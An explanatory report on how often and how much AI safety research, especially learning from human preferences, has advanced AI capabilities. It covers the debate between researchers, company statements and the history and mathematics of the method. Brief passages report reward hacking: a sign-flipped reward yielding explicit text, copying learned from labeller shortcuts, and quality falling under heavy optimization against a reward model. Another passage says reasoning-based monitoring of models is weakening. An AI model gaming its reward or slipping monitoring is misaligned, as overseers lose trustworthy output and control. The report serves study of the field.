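# How often AI safety research has advanced AI capabilities, and how to measure it

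## What counts as safety research advancing capabilities

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Some of it has also made AI systems more capable or more profitable, and people in the field disagree about how often this has happened and how much difference it made. In the best-known case, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach a system a goal by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, presented the method as a step towards addressing concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from what people want. Five years later, OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT and said in the launch post that it had trained the model with a version of this method (OpenAI, 2022).

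Research is safety-motivated if its authors or funders stated at the time that its purpose was to make AI systems safer, whether or not it succeeded. Some test is necessary because there is no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety, as *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found.

General capabilities are what a model can do across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and question answering. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes them similarly, as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. A capability spillover is a gain in general capabilities, or in the speed of AI development, that safety-motivated research causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a "capabilities externality" and do not treat every such gain as bad, since a more capable model may be safer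 in some respects and more dangerous in others. But they want safety researchers to aim for differential progress, which improves safety more than it speeds up capabilities.

Three areas of safety research supply most of the cases in dispute.

Preference learning trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward. In the 2017 version, a person compares two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), so only the difference between the scores matters. The system then trains to earn the highest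 predicted score, and people need to judge only a tiny fraction of its behaviour. For a chatbot, people rank written answers instead of clips.

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Older work might show which parts of an image most affected a model's answer. Mechanistic interpretability, a newer branch, aims at a fuller causal account, something like the algorithm the network has learned. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out the safety argument that watching a model's behaviour may not be enough to guarantee that it is safe, and that knowing the algorithm makes behaviour easier to predict and steer. An engineer could use the same knowledge to build a better network.

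Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included it among its five problems. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), that paper turned philosophical worries about AI into a technical agenda. In one proposed method, debate, a model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have checked the answer directly decides which side won. That decision can serve as a training signal on hard tasks, which developers also need to make models better at those tasks.

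### Three routes

Safety research most clearly advances capabilities when a developer uses a technique from a safety paper to train a commercial model, as happened with RLHF.

A finding can also suggest a new design without anyone reusing the original method. Suppose an interpretability researcher works out how a network copies a phrase from earlier in its input. Someone who reads this might design a more efficient component that does the same job. The new component would contain none of the researcher's code or technique, and the influence might be recorded only in a citation, or not at all.

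Safety-motivated people may also build capable systems themselves. *Building Anthropic* is a recorded conversation among the AI company's co-founders, several of whom had earlier worked at OpenAI. One of them said that RLHF on top of language models "was the whole reason for scaling these models up" (training larger models with more computing power), because the existing models were not clever enough for it. The founders also recalled that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work, partly because they thought that forecasting AI trends would get people to take safety seriously. If that is right, a safety motive helped to produce large language models as well as a method for tuning them. However, the founders were recalling these motives later and have an interest in how the history is told, while the definition above requires a purpose stated at the time.

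Searching only for reused techniques would miss most of the capability advances that came through the other two routes. It would find RLHF in a technical report, but not a team that built a large model because it wanted to test RLHF on one.

### What a claim of spillover has to establish

Take the simplest kind of claim, that a particular piece of published safety research advanced capabilities. It has five parts:

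1. The authors or funders stated a safety purpose at the time.
2. They published the work before the capability gain appeared.
3. Developers used the work, and some document shows that they did.
4. The use produced a gain that someone can measure.
5. Without the work, the gain would have come later.

All five links have to hold. Someone who is 80% sure of each link, given the links before it, should be only about 33% sure of the whole chain. Even in the best-known case, several links are open to question.

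In the introduction to their paper, Christiano and colleagues cited concerns about misaligned objectives, but they also wrote that removing the need for a well-specified reward would let machine learning be applied to more problems. Judged by motive, the paper counts as safety research if a stated safety purpose is enough, but not if safety has to be the only purpose. Much technical safety work probably has similarly mixed motives.

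The order of publication seems clear, since the paper came five years before ChatGPT. But Christiano and colleagues said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and they listed many earlier studies of learning from human ratings and rankings. The contribution they claimed was scaling the approach up from small problems with hand-coded features to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. So the claim that safety research invented learning from preferences is wrong unless the earlier researchers also had a safety purpose. The narrower claim that safety research made the approach work with modern neural networks still holds.

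Documented use depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names RLHF as part of the model's training but gives no further details of the architecture, hardware, data or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI could also have used a less famous technique from a safety paper without leaving any public record of it. Disclosure has not improved since. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave the major developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year before, although the indicators and the set of companies also changed. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that nobody used a technique, and a count from public documents will probably be too low.

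The measured capability gain from safety research depends heavily on the test used. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and the company concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. By this measure, RLHF added almost nothing to GPT-4's capabilities. But multiple-choice exams do not test whether a model can follow unusual instructions or hold a worthwhile conversation, which are abilities that human raters reward. OpenAI also found that raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts, but the two models differed in much more than their RLHF training, so the contribution of RLHF cannot be determined from this comparison.

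The fifth link concerns counterfactual delay, which is how much later a technique would have appeared if the safety researchers had not developed it. Nobody can observe this directly. The earlier papers on preference learning are a reason to think somebody else would have scaled the approach up before long, but nobody had done so by 2017, and it took new work on the reward model and on how to collect comparisons. If the delay was zero, this was a case of adoption, meaning documented use of a technique in building a more capable or more useful model, and the research sped nothing up. Adoption is much easier to establish than spillover, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

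### How often and how much

How often safety research advances capabilities is the share of safety-motivated works that produced a spillover. How much it has advanced them is an amount, measured in months saved or performance gained. The share can be small even when the amount is large, or the reverse.

Imagine 1,000 safety papers, of which ten spill over. Nine of the ten bring some advance forward by a week each and the tenth brings one forward by a year. The frequency is 1%. The total, if the savings simply add up, is 61 weeks, and one paper accounts for 85% of it. Take that paper away and the frequency barely moves, from 1% to 0.9%, while the total falls to nine weeks. A person who says that spillover is rare and a person who says that it has been large could both be right about this imaginary field. (Real savings need not add up. Two techniques that each bring the same product forward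 by a year may save only one year between them.)

There is some reason to expect real spillovers to be this lopsided, because gains from AI algorithms in general seem to be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why training a language model to a given standard took so much less computing in 2023 than with the methods of a decade earlier, by estimating how many times less computing each innovation needs to match the method it replaced. The gains they account for multiply to about 3,360 times. The move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and quantity of training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives these two changes 88% of the total.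 Most of the smaller changes they tested one at a time gave less than a factor of two.

These estimates extrapolate from experiments on very small models and cover only pretraining, so they exclude RLHF. They apply to safety research only by analogy. But if safety research's contributions are similarly concentrated, how much it has advanced capabilities depends on a handful of cases, and a random sample of a hundred safety papers would very likely include none of them. Such a sample could give a fair estimate of how often safety research advances capabilities but almost no information about how much it advances them.

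### How the definition of safety research changes the answer

Measuring how often safety research advances capabilities requires a count of safety research, and that count varies enormously with the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for including any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which brings in work on bias, privacy and misinformation. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a much narrower definition to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and put robustness and explanation of narrower or already deployed models in a separate class. They counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025.

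The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, deliberately defines safety broadly, including robustness, explainability, bias and the testing of deployed systems, and it warns readers to treat its numbers as estimates. Its tracker, *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. Ten spillovers would be about one in 220 of Silva and Oduro's papers and one in 5,600 of ETO's. Much of that gap arises because ETO covers a far wider literature than Silva and Oduro's ten conferences. The difference is smaller but still large between more comparable samples. *Brainrot* (2026) puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, compared with 6.4% for Silva and Oduro.

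The choice of which topics count as safety research also affects the numerator, the number of spillovers into capabilities, so it can raise or lower the measured rate even when the research itself is the same. Adversarial robustness is a model's resilience to inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika analyse truthfulness as a combination of accuracy, honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), and they treat raising accuracy as raising general capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core of 100 safety papers contains ten spillovers. Adding 300 robustness papers with six spillovers among them cuts the rate from 10% to 4%. Adding instead 20 truthfulness papers, 15 of which are spillovers because they raise accuracy in general, increases the rate from 10% to about 21%.

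Some definitions exclude likely spillovers before anyone counts them. ETO ordinarily leaves out papers on the accuracy or efficiency of AI systems in general, and it treats an article as less likely to qualify if it stresses performance gains on benchmarks. These rules are sensible for mapping the field, but they are a problem for measuring spillover because they might exclude a safety-motivated paper that found and reported a large general improvement. ETO also classifies papers by subject, whereas the definition of safety-motivated research depends on stated purpose. ETO's count can therefore include a carmaker's robustness study with a purely commercial aim and omit a safety team's work on scaling.

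Research on making AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) reliable and secure is also hard to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes this work among its priorities. It also describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of agents in the economy, so that progress is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Anyone who counts this work as safety research has to decide whether faster deployment is a spillover from it or one of its purposes.

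## Three views of the record

People who accept the same definitions can still disagree about what has happened. Some think safety research has sped up capabilities enough that researchers should take care not to speed them up further. Others think the effect is real but small. The companies that build the largest models have mostly said that nobody can pursue safety and capabilities separately. These positions took roughly their present form in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out.

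### A large effect, worth avoiding

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, defended that line of work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate has taken place, replied that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a capable language model, in 2020, but the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been controlling what they said. Developers could have written large numbers of example conversations for a model to imitate, but Habryka thought this would have been much more laborious and given them less precise control. He argued that RLHF solved the problem, that ChatGPT became the most successful AI product to date, and that its success set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that it also drew billions of dollars into AI.

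In this argument, RLHF advances capabilities by turning an existing model into something people will pay for, which brings in revenue and investment to fund the computing power for the next model. This can happen even if RLHF doesn't improve a model's exam results, and it barely improved GPT-4's. Habryka also recalled having argued for about two years before this exchange that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks", against people who disagreed. If that recollection is right, Habryka predicted the effect rather than only noticing it in hindsight.

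Hendrycks and Mazeika call for differential progress to avoid such effects. Many measures of safety rise as models become more capable, so a researcher can report a safety gain after simply building a better model. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety.

Hendrycks wants safety researchers to aim for as little capabilities spillover as possible, even though a large safety gain would justify a little spillover if only results mattered. Researchers cannot predict spillover well, they work under competitive pressure, and people who like a project are good at finding reasons to continue it. A strict rule leaves less room for such reasoning than a rule that requires only a favourable ratio of safety to spillover. Safety researchers would still have work to do under the strict rule, since Hendrycks lists adversarial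 robustness, anomaly detection, hidden backdoors and honesty as areas where work has generally improved safety without improving general capabilities.

If Habryka is right about the mechanism, though, this rule covers only part of the problem. Hendrycks does not count commercial value as a general capability, so a method can make a product more valuable without breaking the rule. Unreliability and confident falsehoods keep companies from using AI for many jobs, so a method that fixed them could bring in money and speed up development of the next model even if it raised no benchmark scores.

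For interpretability, the dispute is mainly about publication. Researchers who learn how modern networks work may also learn how to build much better ones, and anyone can use a published finding. Even if they don't think the field is close to such a discovery, supporters of keeping some of this work private can argue that interpretability will lead to serious capability improvements before it explains models well enough to make them safe, so researchers should stop publishing openly before those improvements arrive. Researchers could still share results with people who had promised not to use them for capabilities. But secrecy would hurt the field now, because it is small and needs newcomers, who learn from published work.

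Safety research might also do harm by making a risky system profitable to release. A developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will accept more risk than everyone else would want. For example, it might release a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%, when a fair weighing of everybody's interests would set the limit at 0.1%. Safety research that cuts the chance from 5% to 1% then leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, and the risk from release rises from zero to 1%. But if competition would have forced the release anyway, the same research cuts the risk by four-fifths. The argument therefore applies only where safety problems are holding back a release. Hendrycks accepts that systems that look safe are more likely to reach the market, but thinks this effect is very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities.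 Hendrycks also thinks the objection is too broad, because it would count against warning people about AI, which may attract investment too.

### A small effect

Christiano argued on general grounds that safety research is unlikely to advance capabilities much, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and each additional person in the field adds less than the one before.

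A made-up example shows how these reasons combine. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, five of whom work on safety, and its rate of progress grows with the square root of the effective number of researchers. If the five contributed as much to capabilities as everyone else, they would multiply the rate of progress by √(100/95), a 2.6% increase. If each contributed only a fifth as much, the effective number would rise from 95 to 96 and the increase would be 0.5%. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while it lasted, which he acknowledged was in some sense a lot.

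He also thought that RLHF had little effect on anyone's revenue at the start of 2023, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He thought RLHF would matter more later, but that somebody else would almost certainly have developed it by then. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to the release of an easy-to-use conversational product before the public had noticed how good language models already were.

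Christiano also argued that avoiding useful work would have been bad for safety. Researchers learn much more about how RLHF fails once somebody has built it, and more ambitious methods such as debate use the same techniques for learning from expensive human judgements. Safety researchers who avoided every problem with a commercially useful solution would have little engineering experience when they needed it. He compared this strategy to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

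The general argument is about averages, however, and averages are not very informative if a few techniques account for most of the gains. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of producing each advance. Over hundreds of similar advances, it will produce about 5% of the gains. But if a single advance accounts for nearly all the gains, the group will have produced either almost all of them or almost none, and it makes more sense to examine that advance directly. RLHF may have been such an advance. Habryka made a related point about ChatGPT, arguing that effects on investment are so unequal that anyone estimating the effect of the single biggest product may well guess too low.

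Christiano offered the small average effect as a starting expectation, which the details of a particular case could overturn. He complained that people who believed in a large effect had mostly not engaged with those details realistically. So the general argument is decent evidence about the many safety papers nobody has examined, but weak evidence about RLHF.

It also does not apply to safety-motivated people who set out to build more capable models. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano said that their part in training language models was a better argument against the safety community's record than RLHF was. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several people who later helped found the company had worked out scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with size and data. Partly because of those results, the team went on to lead the training of GPT-3. If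 this work counts as safety-motivated research, we cannot assume that safety researchers were not trying to advance capabilities.

### One kind of progress

Safety researchers had a reason to build such models if their work required them. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that methods such as debate work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a safety method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

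Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a broader claim two weeks earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, there as AI that is generally smarter than humans.) Altman wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, that it is "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately", and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. But he also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. That is possible only if the two can advance at different speeds, so Altman was claiming that they are correlated, which is weaker than claiming that they are the same.

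Anthropic distinguished them more carefully, sorting its research into capabilities work, new methods for training models to behave well, and work that tests whether those methods succeed. It said that it generally did not publish the capabilities work, and that it had used the first version of its model Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before offering it to the public. It placed RLHF among the safety methods even though RLHF makes money. Its reasons were that later safety methods built on RLHF, that better-behaved models can help with alignment research, and that developers may invest more in safety if they see that it makes models more valuable. Habryka, by contrast, counts this increase in value as the main harm.

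Critics pointed out that both companies had a stake in the answer. Andy Matuschak, in notes on Anthropic's essay, objected that it did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), compared OpenAI to an oil company that regrets nothing, plans to keep pumping, and promises to do an excellent job on climate change later. These incentives are a reason to test the companies' claim against data, though they don't make it false.

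OpenAI has since kept the claim but added a large qualification. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it said it wanted to learn how to "optimize safety and capability under a unified objective", and that releasing models step by step helps safety because developers and society learn from each one. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His two examples were RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Advances in reasoning models made this monitoring possible.

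The monitoring example supports both sides, because general progress made this safety tool possible and is now weakening it. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on monitoring less and less, partly because better pretraining was making models much smarter even without writing out any reasoning. He also warned that alignment might not improve fast enough to stay ahead of general intelligence, and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

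Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that safety "does not stand in the way of progress", but that safety standards should come first if meeting them means capabilities grow more slowly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman gave keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

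Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more often described safety and commercial progress as competing for effort. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can change the order in which they build things. They could not do so if safety and capabilities always arrived together. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he said that Anthropic had invested in interpretability when it had no commercial value. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that Anthropic's long safety reports on its models take effort it could have spent on commercial advantage. In February, as Fortune (2026) reported, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear.

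However, Fortune (2026) had reported in January that Anthropic's focus on safety helped it win large business customers. Both can be true, because each piece of safety work may leave the company somewhat worse off while a reputation for doing such work attracts customers.

### Where the views part

Part of the dispute is about who deserves the credit. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano objected that equally generous credit would then have to go to the transformer, GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and much else, and the shares would add up to far more than 100%. But shares of credit need not add up to 100%. Another commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone, so each is responsible for all of it and their shares add up to 200%.

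RLHF could have had a large effect on investment even if many other things had equally large effects. If 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by 10 units, the total typically varies by √(100 × 10²) = 100 units, not 1,000, because many of the pushes cancel out.

The views also differ on whether the work would have happened anyway. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal from the GPT-2 period, describes a rough consensus that safety researchers need not worry much about advancing capabilities. The best argument for this, according to the proposal, was that somebody else would probably do the same work within about six months. Its author had dropped ambitious capabilities projects and seen others carry them out soon afterwards. But the author did not know of anyone who had systematically checked the argument, and suspected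 that researchers might accept it because it let them continue their work.

Habryka argued that if researchers justified RLHF as safety work by saying it might not happen without them, they were also responsible for its effect on capabilities. Christiano answered that RLHF was always going to happen. Companies would have developed it later, once it mattered commercially, and doing it early let safety researchers start on the next problem sooner. That answer holds only if companies would have been ready by the time the demand appeared. Habryka doubted that they would have been, arguing that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which hardly counted because many of the same people worked there. Both estimated the time lost in weeks, but their estimates differed severalfold.

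Knowing how often spillover happens would settle only part of this disagreement. Habryka's case rests on one very large spillover, so it would still hold if 99% of safety papers had no effect on capabilities. Christiano's would still hold if a third of them had a tiny effect. Frequency matters more to the claim that safety and capabilities progress are inseparable. If that were strictly true, nearly every safety method that worked would also make models more capable, and a good number of exceptions would refute it. The weaker claim that the two are correlated allows for exceptions, and researchers can look for them, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

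Finally, the views differ on whether faster capabilities progress is harmful on balance. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would create an overhang, a gap between what AI systems could do and what people believed they could do. Progress would be slower at first, but once people discovered their mistake, spending would rise faster and from a lower base. Altman made a similar argument about computing power in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. If AGI comes sooner, he argued, there will be less spare computing power for it to use at once, so the later stages are likely to be more gradual.

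Whether delay still helps safety overall depends on when safety research is most productive. Suppose that doing without RLHF slows progress by ten weeks, but faster progress later makes up seven of them. Safety researchers gain ten weeks while models are weak and lose seven when models are close to being dangerous. This is a net loss for safety research if a late week is worth more than 10/7, or about 1.4, early weeks. If faster progress later makes up only two weeks, a late week has to be worth more than five early ones. Christiano believes that the great majority of effective safety work will happen late, when researchers can study deception and similar failures in real systems, so he would presumably value a late week at more than 1.4 early ones. He cautiously concluded that these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

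The argument assumes that early success mainly corrects people's beliefs, but it may also change who is competing and how much they spend. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought in more competitors, that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing labs, and that regulation would be much harder with both of them committed to the race. If the new money pays for more chips, the stock of computing power grows, and later progress need not be more gradual. Another commenter was less worried about regulation, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with, and a sudden wave of disruptive products might make the public want more regulation.

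## How learning from human preferences went from safety project to standard training

Habryka and Christiano disagree about how much RLHF mattered, but both attribute it to safety researchers, who did develop the version that companies adopted. The idea of training a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour is older, and the people who first worked on it had other aims.

### Before 2017

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) described a program that learned to play Tetris from a person who watched it and signaled approval or disapproval. The program built a model of these signals and chose the moves the model predicted the person would like best. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs without a trainer. Some earlier researchers had used people's approval directly as a reward, whereas TAMER's model could replace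 the trainer's feedback once it stopped, as a modern reward model does.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) gives two reasons for having people train machines through feedback. Machines could learn from fewer real-world trials, which are expensive, and people who cannot program could teach them. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car, which should not have to learn by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. This is a safety concern in the everyday sense, but the paper's goal was cheaper and easier training.

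Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind. A swarm's designer knows what the whole group should do but not what reward to give each robot, and often cannot demonstrate the right behaviour. An expert can still watch a new behaviour and judge whether it is better than the best one so far. Their algorithm fitted a scoring rule to these comparisons and used it to choose the next behaviour to show the expert. On two small test problems, including a simulated cancer treatment, a couple of dozen comparisons were enough to find a good behaviour.

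Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) gave this kind of work a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) estimated a reward function from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, without a model of the environment. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) reviewed the field in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They gave a practical reason for the research, which was that writing a good reward function by hand takes a lot of knowledge about the task. So the idea of learning a reward from people's comparisons did not come from safety-motivated research, and any capability spillover must come from what safety researchers did with it.

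### From simulated robots to language models

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he expected training AI systems on people's evaluations to eventually run into serious trouble, because people cannot always judge the consequences of what a system does. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that learning from such expensive evaluations was impractical, so this problem did not interest them. He worked on RLHF partly to get past that objection. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

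The 2017 experiments largely answered the objection about cost. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing, but it beat the standard algorithm at a racing game in which people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although there was no obvious way to write a reward for a backflip. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

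"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns. When people made all their comparisons at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

Christiano wanted to move to language models immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype using an older type of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, hoping to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build a lot of infrastructure for training language models while other researchers at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2.

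In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called their work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On capability, they argued that imitating human text does not teach a model to correct the mistakes it makes when it writes by itself. Their safety motive was that methods such as debate require people and models to communicate in natural language.

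"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For two tasks that involved continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 human judgements, each picking the best of four continuations, were enough. People preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 86% when it was vivid description.

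Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time, but they liked the article's first three sentences even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers had been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and that this had taught the model to copy.

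The same team also discovered by accident how general the technique was. A coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the term that kept the text natural. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers were asleep, the model learned to produce only that kind of text, in fluent English. RLHF trains a model to produce whatever earns a high reward, so a company can use it to improve a product as easily as a safety team can use it to improve a model's behaviour.

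### How the algorithm works

Training begins with a language model that can already attempt the task. As in the 2017 version, people compare its outputs and a reward model learns to predict their choices from the difference between two scores. If a person prefers answer w, with score r_w, to answer l, with score r_l, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

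Here σ(r_w − r_l) is the probability the reward model assigns to the choice the person made. Bradley and Terry published this way of modelling paired comparisons in 1952. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1), or 73%. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training then changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller didn't choose. It widens the gap with a weight of 0.27 if the labeller chose A, and narrows it with a weight of 0.73 if the labeller chose B.

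In the next stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's language teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that limits how far the model can move in one update. They also subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the model actually trains on

R = r − β ln(π / π₀),

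where π is the tuned model's probability of giving that answer, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model has never seen and may score wrongly.

If A and B are the only possible answers, we can calculate where training should end. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, and β is 0.5. The odds of A become 0.25 × e² = 1.85, which is a probability of 65%. After the penalty, the reward for A is 1.2 − 0.5 × ln(0.65/0.20), or about 0.61. B has become less likely, so its penalty turns into a bonus, and its reward is 0.2 − 0.5 × ln(0.35/0.80), also about 0.61. Because the two rewards are now equal,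 training would not shift the probabilities any further. With β at 1, the probability of A would rise only to 40%. With β at 0.1, it would rise to 99.98%, and the reward model would determine the answer almost entirely.

Optimizing a model too heavily against a reward model can make its output worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of models against the same reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

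### Summaries, then instructions

Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries in their 2020 paper, and wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. They argued that a summary that makes up facts does little harm and is easy to catch, but that more powerful systems are likely to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

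To avoid the copying problem, the researchers gathered comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

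This gap is hard to interpret, partly because the tuned models wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the advantage in the larger model, which had 6.7 billion parameters. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the team could not put the same effort into collecting excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from careful human data rather than from reinforcement learning.

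In Christiano's account, the work in this paper refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team began applying it to products, an effort Ryan Lowe eventually led. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike took over the team.

The product work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it as a project of OpenAI's alignment team and part of a wider programme to align AI systems with human intentions. They argued that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so a model trained only on the first goal is misaligned. They also noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a building block.

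About 40 contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers for each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, all from customers trying earlier versions of the model, and needed no human labels.

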